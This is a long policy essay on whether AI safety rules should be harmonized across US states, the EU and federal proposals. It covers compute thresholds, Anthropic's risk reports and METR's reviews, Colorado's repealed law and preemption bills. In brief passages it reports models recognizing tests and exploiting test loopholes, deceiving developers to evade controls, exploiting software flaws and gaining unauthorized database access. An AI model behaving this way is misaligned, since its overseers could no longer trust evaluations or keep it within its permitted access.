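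Lobbying is making the laws more alike, and so is the overlap among the people and groups who work on them. CSIS points out that the same few companies, civil society groups and academics have worked on frontier AI rules in several places at once. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, worked on both the EU code and the California expert report. These people carry ideas between governments quickly, which helps if the ideas are good but also makes the three laws more likely to share a mistake.

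CSIS supports its claim about states as laboratories by noting that the strictest proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. This is evidence about which laws can pass. No state has tried banning the release of dangerous models or requiring a shutdown switch, so nobody knows whether either would have made AI safer or driven developers away. The states have mostly tested whether governors and companies like their ideas, and Wiseman and Owen warn that politicians may care most about this kind of result.

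### Colorado's law that never applied

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI, SB 205, but the state later backed away from it. The law dealt with discrimination rather than catastrophes, and covered AI used in important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, insurance and health care. Companies that built or used such systems would have had to take care to avoid discriminatory results, and those that used them would also have had to run risk management programs and assess each system's likely effects.

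Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law with reservations about its complexity and soon formed a group to propose changes. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in both their regular and special sessions in 2025, and postponed the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later, in line with the president's December 2025 order against state AI laws. According to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*, the department argued that the law forced companies to speak, made them treat people differently by race and sex, and was too burdensome. On 27 April a federal court approved an agreement with xAI in which the state's attorney general promised not to enforce the law until after a ruling on xAI's request to block it.

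Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 189, four days later, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law no longer requires companies to avoid discriminatory results, run risk management programs or carry out impact assessments. Instead, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, a company must tell people when AI will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, it must explain the AI's role, let them correct wrong information and, where commercially reasonable, have a person review the case. These duties start in January 2027, though xAI may challenge them as well.

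Colorado repealed its law before it took effect, so nobody knows whether the impact assessments would have reduced discrimination or cost as much as opponents feared. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) says that Colorado removed important safety and testing requirements, while many businesses say that it removed a pointless burden. Neither side has results from the law to support its view. The constitutional question also remains unsettled, because the court approved a deal between the parties and never ruled on xAI's arguments.

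The episode suggests that passing a broad law two years before it takes effect gives opponents time to organize, and that a state that legislates early may have to defend its law against the federal government as well as a company. But it's hard to say how much each pressure mattered. Polis had wanted changes from the start, and his working group was already meeting before xAI sued, so the lawsuit can't be the only cause. The lawsuit and the approaching start date probably both made legislators hurry.

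Colorado could still have learned more than it did. Some companies had presumably begun preparing for the 2024 law, and the state could have asked them what a trial assessment cost and whether it found any problems. It could also have applied the assessments to one kind of decision first, such as lending, and compared the results with those for hiring. Without such evidence, legislators in other states can conclude only that powerful people disliked Colorado's law, not that such laws fail.

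### What a staged trial could measure

A state could learn more by starting with a much smaller question and planning what to measure. Suppose it let an AI system prescribe acne creams from a short list without a doctor's visit, and loosened the supervision in stages. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians would review the decisions after the fact, and then they would check a weekly sample.

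Such a trial would have several features of an experiment that the frontier laws and Colorado's law lack. It would address a clear question, whether the AI can prescribe these drugs safely with less supervision. The reviews would measure how often a physician disagrees with the AI. The state would start with its strictest supervision, so it could catch early mistakes before they reached a patient.

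Without a comparison group of similar patients who see a doctor in the usual way, the trial still couldn't easily show whether the AI does better or worse than ordinary care. It would also be small, so it could miss serious errors. If the AI got 3 percent of prescriptions seriously wrong, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no such mistake among the first 100 patients. With 500 patients, there would be the same chance of missing an error rate of 0.6 percent. Missing errors at these rates may be acceptable for acne cream but not for a drug that can kill.

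Judging safety by counting accidents would be even less adequate for frontier AI, where the worst outcome might happen once and affect the whole world. A state could still borrow the idea of loosening supervision in stages. For example, it could have outside experts check a developer's safety tests before each release, and relax this only after the checks have repeatedly found nothing wrong. The experts could measure how reliable the tests are without waiting for a disaster.

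No other state has had time to use Utah's results. Others will be able to use them only if Utah publishes the rates of disagreement and the reasons for it, not just an announcement that the pilot went well.

### What the states have not measured

Imitation and political bargaining have so far shaped state AI laws much more than learning from results has. New York and Illinois copied a law that had produced no results, and what they added or removed depended heavily on who was in the negotiations. California had no outcomes to study either, but it did learn from analysis. After SB 1047 failed, it asked experts what to do and used much of their advice. Bargaining still decided which advice became law, as the legislature followed the recommendations on disclosure but dropped those on audits.

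States could learn more as their AI laws begin to produce data. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that from January 2027 California must publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents and another on whistleblowers. Illinois can use its yearly reports, which start in 2029, to recommend changes to its law. These reports give both states a regular occasion to revise their rules, something many laws lack.

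The reports may contain too little information to be very useful. Both states will combine the incidents and remove identifying details. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public can't get the underlying California reports through records requests, and that even the versions legislators see may be partly redacted. Some of this secrecy is justified because a detailed report could show an attacker how to repeat an incident. But without the details, another state can't tell whether a rule worked, or even whether two states are counting the same event.

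Comparing the totals wouldn't help much either. The same developers must report to all three states, and most incidents will not be specific to one state. If New York reported nine incidents in a year and California reported six, the two states probably interpreted the definition differently, or a developer failed to file. The difference would not mean that New York was more dangerous.

The totals will leave out many informative events, including most near misses, a kind of event that aviation regulators learn a great deal from. Illinois's definition, which closely follows California's, mostly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic damage. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Singer and colleagues note that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained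 unauthorized access to outside databases. If nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive its developer, the law would usually not require a report.

A low count would also be ambiguous, because it could mean that developers had become safer, had been lucky, or had not reported what went wrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Illinois audits could help, because an auditor who examines how a company handles incidents might find some that it should have reported.

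States can still test how a shorter reporting deadline affects incident reports if they act soon. Throughout 2026, California's 15-day deadline was the only one in force. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. If California recorded how many days after discovery each incident was reported and how much the first report left out, it could compare the two years and see whether the shorter deadline led to faster warnings or only less complete ones. Other things will change between 2026 and 2027, including the models, and there may be very few incidents to compare, but this would still be better evidence than any state had when it chose its deadline.

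Some of the most useful information is unrelated to incidents, and no state has to publish it. It includes how often a safety test led a developer to delay or change a model, what compliance costs, and whether developers' frameworks became stricter or vaguer once the law made them binding. Researchers can study changes in the frameworks by comparing published versions, but they need the companies' help with the other two questions. The states would also have to ask for the same information in the same form, which is one kind of harmonization that would make their remaining differences more useful.

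## Whether AI safety practice is ready for one standard

Lock-in does the most harm when the standard is poor. If governments agreed on a worldwide standard for frontier AI today, they would probably borrow from current laws a computing threshold that determines which developers are covered, a duty to write a safety framework and test models against it, and technical standards for the details. How well these measures work now is a reasonable guide to the quality of the rules a global standard would lock in.

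### Computing thresholds

The EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations and the US states' threshold of 10^26, also used in President Biden's 2023 executive order, treat computing power as a proxy for danger. Lawmakers chose it because models trained with more computing power have usually been more capable, and more capable models can usually do more harm. Developers can also estimate how much computing a training run will need before it begins, so a government can act before the model exists.

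The link between training compute and capability is getting weaker. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes several ways to build a highly capable model under a threshold. One is to use more computing power when the model answers a question, for example by letting it reason for longer or generating many answers and choosing the best. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model used this way. The second model would fall below both thresholds, because neither counts computing power used to run the model.

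Developers can also improve a model after its initial training by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. This typically takes less than 1 percent of the original computing power, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). California counts fine-tuning toward its threshold, but such a small addition rarely changes whether a model crosses it, even though the fine-tuning could make the model much better at finding software flaws.

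Efficiency gains also matter, and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek show how much. DeepSeek publishes enough detail to estimate the computing power used to train them. The usual estimate is 6 times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) active for each token, times the number of tokens (small pieces of text or images) in the training data.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
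|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 49 billion | 16 billion |
| Training tokens | 33 trillion | 45 trillion |
| Estimated operations in initial training | 9.7 × 10^24 | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| Share of the EU threshold | 97 percent | 43 percent |
| Share of the US state threshold | 9.7 percent | 4.3 percent |

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that, after initial training alone, V4.1-Flash had knowledge, reasoning and coding abilities comparable to V4-Pro's and did 5 to 10 percent better on tests that DeepSeek had held back. DeepSeek had matched its larger model within months, using less than half the computing power. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro was itself only about three to six months behind the best models in reasoning. Yet its initial training used about a tenth of the computing power at which the state laws start to apply.

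V4-Pro's estimated training compute is also just below the EU threshold of 10^25. The estimate leaves out all training after the initial phase, and just over 3 percent more would put the model above the threshold. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, then trained one model to imitate them. Whether V4-Pro exceeds the threshold could depend on whether the specialists' training counts.

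Outsiders often have even less information. When a developer doesn't publish these details, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, estimates the computing power from a model's test scores. When it checked this method on models whose totals were known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For one Chinese model, Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. A regulator can demand the real number only from developers it has authority over.

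A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 training operations by the end of 2028. Many of them will probably be well behind the frontier by then. The threshold could burden developers of these unremarkable models while missing a more dangerous one trained with less compute.

Researchers disagree about whether regulators should use compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) lists some who support them if governments design them well, some who would avoid them as a poor proxy for risk, and others who would use them only alongside more direct measures. The evidence fits the last view best, because a threshold is useful for initial screening but unreliable as the final test of a model's risk. EU law partly reflects this. The Commission can designate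 a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach, and a provider above the threshold can argue that its model poses no such risk. The state definitions have no similar exceptions. A global standard that copied only the EU's number would omit these exceptions, which are the part of the EU's rule that best corrects the threshold's errors.

### Safety frameworks and capability tests

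A law that requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks specifies few details itself, which is an advantage while nobody knows the right ones. But it works only if developers can measure the dangers their frameworks describe and report the results candidly. The best test of this so far concerns how much Anthropic's models speed up the company's research. If AI helps build its successors, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has safeguards for them.

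Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for how much AI speeds up its research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, provided that automation is a plausible cause. In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was above two.

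The nonprofit evaluator METR read both versions and calculated from one of Anthropic's main indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two." METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

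METR also used internal data and staff interviews to study how fast Anthropic was progressing by October. Most of the team judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. The main analysis of test scores gave a figure of 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

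With that much uncertainty, a dispute over whether the figure was slightly below or above two isn't strong evidence of bad faith. The more serious problem is that readers of the public report could not see how close the estimate was to two. A threshold of exactly two also requires more precision than anyone can currently provide. If a global standard imposed expensive duties at that threshold, developers would have a strong reason to choose assumptions that kept their estimates below it.

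Outside review helped here, but Anthropic controlled what outsiders could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. It may well have helped them, but without it readers have to trust METR's judgment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the part of the August report about misaligned models, those that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers worked from the report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review, although it made no redactions.

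Existing tests are also becoming less useful. A test "saturates" when models do so well on it that it can no longer distinguish a capable model from a more capable one. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated by August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities were getting harder to measure. An international list of required tests could therefore become uninformative within months of adoption.

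A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic says in the limitations of its August report that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, warns that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a developer could miss a dangerous capability before release. If every country relied on the same test, a model that recognized it could mislead all of them.

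### Europe's delayed technical standards

The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as being accurate and robust enough for their purpose. Technical standards give companies a detailed way to comply. A company that follows an approved standard gets a "presumption of conformity," meaning regulators assume it has met the corresponding requirement unless they find otherwise.

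The European Commission asked for these standards in 2023. They were due in August 2025, but Euronews reported in April 2025 that they would not be ready until 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two bodies responsible, adopted exceptional measures to finish by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group to complete six of the most delayed drafts. That target was later than the original August 2026 start date for the high-risk duties, which the Digital Omnibus has since postponed. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must also check each standard against the law after publication before the standard can confer the presumption.

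In *What happened*, Smith cites several causes: the complexity of the work, the standards bodies' limited resources, an already tight schedule, and requirements in the AI Act that no existing international standard covered. The committee also had to reach consensus among an unusually large and diverse membership. In a later account, Smith adds that members argued over working methods and who could take part, and that many of these disputes arose because working quickly conflicted with reaching broad agreement. The small drafting group should be faster, but it has fewer people to notice mistakes.

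A global standard would probably take even longer, since the United States and China would have to agree. But formal standards are not the only option. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models took about ten months, from September 2024 to July 2025. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies and other groups, and national standards bodies did not have to vote on it. The code is voluntary, however, and the experts could leave many details to developers.

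### How quickly each rule can change

The table compares how easily governments, standards bodies or developers could correct four kinds of rule that a global agreement might use.

| Rule | Who can change it | What the change requires | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The EU's computing threshold | The European Commission, by delegated act | The European Parliament and the Council get three months to object, and can extend this by three more | Several months, plus drafting |
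| California's definition of a frontier model | The legislature, which receives yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology | An ordinary bill and the governor's signature | About a year |
| An international technical standard | Members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | Committee drafting and votes by national bodies | About three years for a new standard, often less for an amendment |
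| A developer's own safety framework | The developer | In California, publishing any important change and the reasons for it within 30 days | Almost none |

California's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Because ordinary bills usually take effect in the January after they pass, a correction recommended on that date would normally start in January 2028 at the earliest. ISO reviews each standard at least every five years. That would be reasonable for the dimensions of a shipping container, but AI can change much faster. In a few months, DeepSeek more than halved the training needed for a given level of ability.

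A regulator that can change a rule quickly may not do so. The Commission has been able to amend its threshold since August 2024, yet 10^25 was still in force when Ansari reviewed the law in September 2026, even though training methods had changed. The Commission may have good reasons for keeping it.

Harmonization can also remove the advantage of having a fast procedure for updating rules. If the EU and California promised to keep the same threshold, the Commission could draft a new one within months but would have to wait for California's legislature before applying it. The slower government would set the pace of change, much as happened with the Basel banking rules.

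A developer's framework is the easiest to update, but also to weaken. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons between its two risk reports of 2026. Such changes can reflect a better understanding of the danger, or they can let a company move a limit as its models approach it. Outsiders may struggle to tell which.

### The case for agreeing now

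A flawed common rule should be compared with the alternative, which in most countries is no rule on frontier AI at all. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends computing thresholds on this basis. Computing power measures risk only indirectly, but governments can count operations objectively and intervene early. Capability tests can't replace thresholds as the main trigger for regulation, because no set of tests covers every danger. If efficiency gains make a threshold outdated, regulators should be able to revise it quickly rather than abandon it.

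*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by the state's expert group (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), similarly calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary." The group wants lawmakers to be able to change a threshold's value or replace computing power with a different measure. It also warns that early choices can shape policy for a long time, which can be a reason for caution. But waiting may also lock in developers' own practices, because companies build teams, software and contracts around whatever they do in the meantime.

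Shared testing methods could also help researchers learn faster. Suppose one model completes 40 percent of a British set of hacking tasks, and another completes 60 percent of an American set. Nobody can tell whether the second model is more dangerous or its tasks were easier. If testers in both countries used the same tasks and gave the models the same number of attempts, they could compare the results and combine them with those from other countries. Even a mediocre test may be more informative if everyone uses it, at least until developers start training models to pass it.

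Delay also matters more as progress accelerates. If Anthropic's models are now improving twice as fast as before, a year of negotiation allows as much progress as two years used to. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. If that gap holds and a standard started today takes three years to write, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model today could be available to download more than two years before the standard is finished.

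These are strong arguments for duties that do little harm if they turn out to be mistaken, such as publishing a framework or reporting an incident. The METR dispute also supports such duties, since outsiders could challenge Anthropic's account only because the company had set a threshold and published a report. The arguments are weaker for a rule that requires every developer to pass a particular test or install a particular safeguard, because if the rule is wrong, every developer makes the same mistake. Fast progress makes delay more harmful, but it also makes detailed rules go out of date sooner. According to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), copying an existing rule keeps things simple but entrenches that rule, while writing a different one adds complexity but may improve on it.

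### Measurements, incident reports and safeguards

Governments can avoid part of this dilemma by agreeing on how to measure and report risks before they agree on what developers must do about them. For example, they could count training operations the same way but set different thresholds. Harmonizing safeguards goes further because it requires every developer to use the same protections.

The estimates of Anthropic's acceleration show why common measurements would help. METR's figure was about 2, but in informal polls the company's staff said that its best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. Both could be right because, as Cotra points out, research also depends on computing power for experiments, and good ideas get harder to find. She estimates very roughly that staff might need to work ten times faster for overall progress to double. Without an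 agreed definition, two companies in the same situation could report accelerations of 2 and 12.

Agreeing early on how to measure something can prevent trouble later. Faveri and colleagues include nanomaterials, which contain extremely small particles, among their cases. The EU recommended a definition based on particle size in 2011, before laboratories could reliably apply it to many products. The NanoDefine research project then spent four years developing methods. AI regulators could face the same problem if they set limits on "dangerous capabilities" before agreeing how to test for them.

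Shared incident reports would be useful for a similar reason. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months. These programs screen for dangerous requests, in this case about chemical and biological weapons. The US state laws would probably not require a company to report such a gap if nobody was hurt. If developers everywhere had to report serious safeguard failures in a common format, others could check for the same fault, whichever safeguards they used.

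Common measurements carry some risk, especially when a large reward or penalty depends on one, as with Basel's risk weights. An AI test that determined whether a model could be sold would similarly encourage developers to train for the test. Regulators could reduce this problem by agreeing on how to run and report tests while keeping several sets of tasks, some of them secret.

Safeguards are much less ready for a common rule. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or control how people use a trained model, and found that fifteen already have a commercial technical basis. But this assumes that the company running the model cooperates and that users have limited skills. Ansari rated none of the twenty adequate against a capable government that runs a model itself. Fine-tuning can also remove protections built into a model, though controls on the platform that hosts it may survive.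 If a worldwide standard relied on built-in protections, a developer could satisfy it when releasing an open-weight model, and someone who downloaded the model could soon remove the protections.

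## Proposals that combine a common minimum with local variation

A common minimum can stop the weakest jurisdiction from endangering everyone else, and local variation can help governments find and correct mistakes. Many proposals try to get both benefits. They differ in which risks they reduce and who can block them.

A federal floor lets states add to a safety rule that is too weak, but if the rule is useless or harmful, every state must keep it until Congress acts. If Congress had made California's old furniture standard a federal floor in 1990, no state could have dropped the open-flame test. A federal law that also bars states from adding to its rules is both a floor and a ceiling, so only Congress can correct a mistake in either direction.

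### The American fight over preemption

American politicians have argued about this choice since 2025. The table shows how the main federal proposals would treat a state whose rules on frontier AI are stricter than the federal ones.

| Proposal | Stricter state rules | Federal rules in their place | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Blocked for ten years | None | Rejected by the Senate |
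| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Exposed to lawsuits and loss of federal money | None yet | In force |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Frozen for three years if they regulate model development | Safety frameworks, incident reports, licensed auditors | Reworked into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Barred indefinitely on three subjects | Much the same, plus emergency orders | In House committees |
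| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Kept | An updated FRONTIER Act | Summary published, text to follow |
| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 | Kept | Safety frameworks, incident reports, emergency powers | Outline only |

The moratorium covered far more than frontier safety. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains that it would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that limit or regulate AI, while allowing laws that make AI easier to use. In May 2025, 40 state attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to reject it, because Congress had passed nothing to replace the protections the moratorium would remove. Supporters offered to shorten it to five years, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July.

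President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) argues that 50 sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for startups, and that American companies can't win a race with foreign adversaries under heavy regulation. It also objects that some state laws force "ideological bias" into models or regulate conduct in other states. The order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and directed the Commerce Department to deny some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. It called for a federal law to override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centers or a state's own use of AI.

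Although an executive order can't repeal a state law, the threat of losing funding can keep a state from passing one. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that Tennessee's frontier AI bill was gutted after the White House intervened, and that a Missouri bill on AI liability met resistance because the state might lose $900 million in broadband funding. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

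The complaint about startups is weak for frontier safety, because the three state laws are similar and put their main duties only on large developers. It would be stronger if another twenty states each wrote a different audit rule.

### What Congress would give in return

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered states more in exchange for giving up some of their power to regulate AI. Their Great American AI Act would have required large developers to hire federally licensed auditors, who would report every six months. It would also have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

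Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls this draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. He sees an advantage in federal regulation because the Commerce Department can write detailed rules and has far more expertise than any state agency. He gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in cursory terms. Under the draft, the department could have set a minimum quality for such documents.

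Bullock mainly objects that nobody knows how far the freeze would reach. He expects courts to look at what a state law does, not just at its wording. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk, because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which only federal law could do. A state rule on chatbots for children might be struck down for the same reason if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. The freeze would also have stopped states from responding to new dangers from 2027 through 2029. Because Congress passes AI laws much less easily than states do, Bullock fears it would leave a 2026 framework in place indefinitely.

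Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause before they introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. The changes won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. But it is unclear what "new" means. The summary describes the clause as aimed at the existing California, New York and Illinois laws, so a court might have to decide whether it covers them.

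The sponsors narrowed the clause but also removed its three-year limit. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects to removing the limit. It also objects that states would lose their powers immediately, while the system of outside verifiers would take years to build.

The deadlines in *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) support the point about timing. The government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the first suitable one getting its license. Even if the government licensed one on the day it finished the rules, the hiring deadline would come about 18 months after the act became law. A law passed in January 2027 could cancel Illinois's audits, due from January 2028, months before the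 verifiers it requires had to start work. The bill also requires a simpler yearly audit of compliance, which might fill some of the gap.

Another weakness is that the official in charge may be unable to lower the computing threshold that determines which developers the bill covers. The summary mentions only a power to raise it. With only that power, the official could excuse developers that have fallen behind the frontier but could not extend the bill to a dangerous model trained with less computing power. If states can't cover such a model either, Congress would have to pass another law.

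### Who wants a floor, and who could block it

The bill's sponsors argue that developers need one clear standard. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), the Democrat Scott Peters contrasts the bill's uniform rules with a "fifty-state patchwork". Companies like the single standard more than the requirements attached to it. The trade group NetChoice broadly supported the June draft but called its audits "aggressive", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.

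In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the bill would have overridden state frontier laws much as the FRONTIER Act would, and would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could not have set standards for what counts as a safe model. Anthropic's head of federal affairs later said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

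In September, safety groups including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies sent the Senate a letter, published by ARI (2026), asking for binding minimum standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. They warned Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, has also called for a federal minimum. A federal minimum also has Republican support. Celeste Maloy of Utah, who co-sponsors the SAFE AI Act, says in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the bill leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

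Trahan moved to this position on 19 November, the day the SAFE AI Act's sponsors released their outline. According to Broadband Breakfast, the revised FRONTIER Act would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal one and displace weaker ones. The bill text had not appeared when Targeted News Service carried the announcement, and it will have to define "more protective". A state might require a brief incident report within 72 hours, for example, while federal law requires a full technical account within 15 days. Either rule could be called more protective, because the state would get its report sooner but with less detail. A developer that had to go to court to find out which rule applies would lose much of the certainty that a national law is supposed to provide.

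Neither side can easily pass its preferred version. Republicans have needed seven Democratic votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, as PYMNTS notes, and Democrats will control the House from January 2027. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, concludes that overriding state laws will require a bipartisan deal. A federal floor would need the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, and Trump asked for the opposite kind of law in his order. Congress had passed neither version as of early December. For now the deadlock preserves regulatory diversity, but it leaves most states with no rules on frontier AI.

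### Expiry dates and federal safe harbors

A compromise might let states experiment first and harmonize once there are results. CSIS likewise treats the state laws as a possible blueprint for a federal framework. Callander and Harstad's model suggests that the prospect of later harmonization can encourage experiments, under fairly narrow conditions. But the central government in the model waits to see which policy works, whereas the June draft copied some of California's transparency provisions almost word for word, according to Bullock, before that law had produced any published results.

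The draft's three-year limit would have set a date for Congress to reconsider the new system. However, Roll Call reports that the powers of the federal agency running the system would have ended at the same time. If Congress had not agreed on a renewal, the country would have lost its federal regulator just as states regained their powers, and some states might by then have disbanded the offices that enforced their laws.

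Such a failure is quite possible. The same draft would have renewed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats. That law had an expiry date, and a long-term renewal stalled, partly because of political objections to a federal cybersecurity agency. It would be safer to let only the ban on state laws expire, so that the federal duties would remain as a minimum if Congress deadlocked. Congress could also delay the ban until the federal verifiers are ready.

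Scheduled reviews are less drastic, but they are more useful when there are different rules to compare. The FRONTIER Act would require yearly reports to Congress on safety incidents from 2028. If every state had to follow the same rules by then, the reports could show whether incidents had become more or less common, but not whether a different rule would have worked better.

A safe harbor lets a state keep its law without making companies comply twice. The equivalence tests in the three state laws serve this purpose. Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that once Illinois accepts a federal standard as equivalent to its own, a developer can declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. Illinois then treats the developer as compliant as long as it meets that standard, and treats a failure to meet it as a violation of Illinois law. The developer follows one set of rules, which both governments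 can enforce.

This reduces duplication without requiring Illinois to trust Congress indefinitely. If Congress later weakened the federal standard, it would presumably no longer match, and the state's own rules would apply again. For the same reason, companies get less certainty than they would from preemption. The June draft's 15-day deadline for incident reports would have matched California's deadline, but probably not the 72-hour deadline in Illinois and New York. Each state decides whether a federal standard is good enough, so any of them can refuse companies the relief they want. None of the three safe harbors has any effect until a federal standard exists.

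### Approved departures and sandboxes

Romano's *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* proposes letting a country depart from the common Basel banking rules and use its own. This is the reverse of a safe harbor, which lets companies follow the common rule instead of the local one. The country would submit its plan to the other Basel members for review. If they approved it, they would monitor its effect on the global financial system and withdraw their approval if they found that it had increased systemic risk. The departures would show which rules work in which circumstances.

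Suppose an international AI standard required every developer to run the same biology tests before releasing a model. Japan might ask to replace them with a month of trials by outside scientists. Other countries could adopt the trials if they found dangers that the standard tests had missed, but Japan would have to return to the common rule if the trials missed dangers that the standard tests had caught.

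Monitoring works best when harm builds up gradually, as when banks borrow more each year, and much less well when a single release can do the damage. If Japan's trials missed a dangerous ability in an open-weight model, the other members could withdraw their approval, but nobody could recall the model. Such a procedure is therefore safer for deciding how to test than for deciding whether to test at all. A country could also run both sets of tests for a while, which would cost more but allow a direct comparison.

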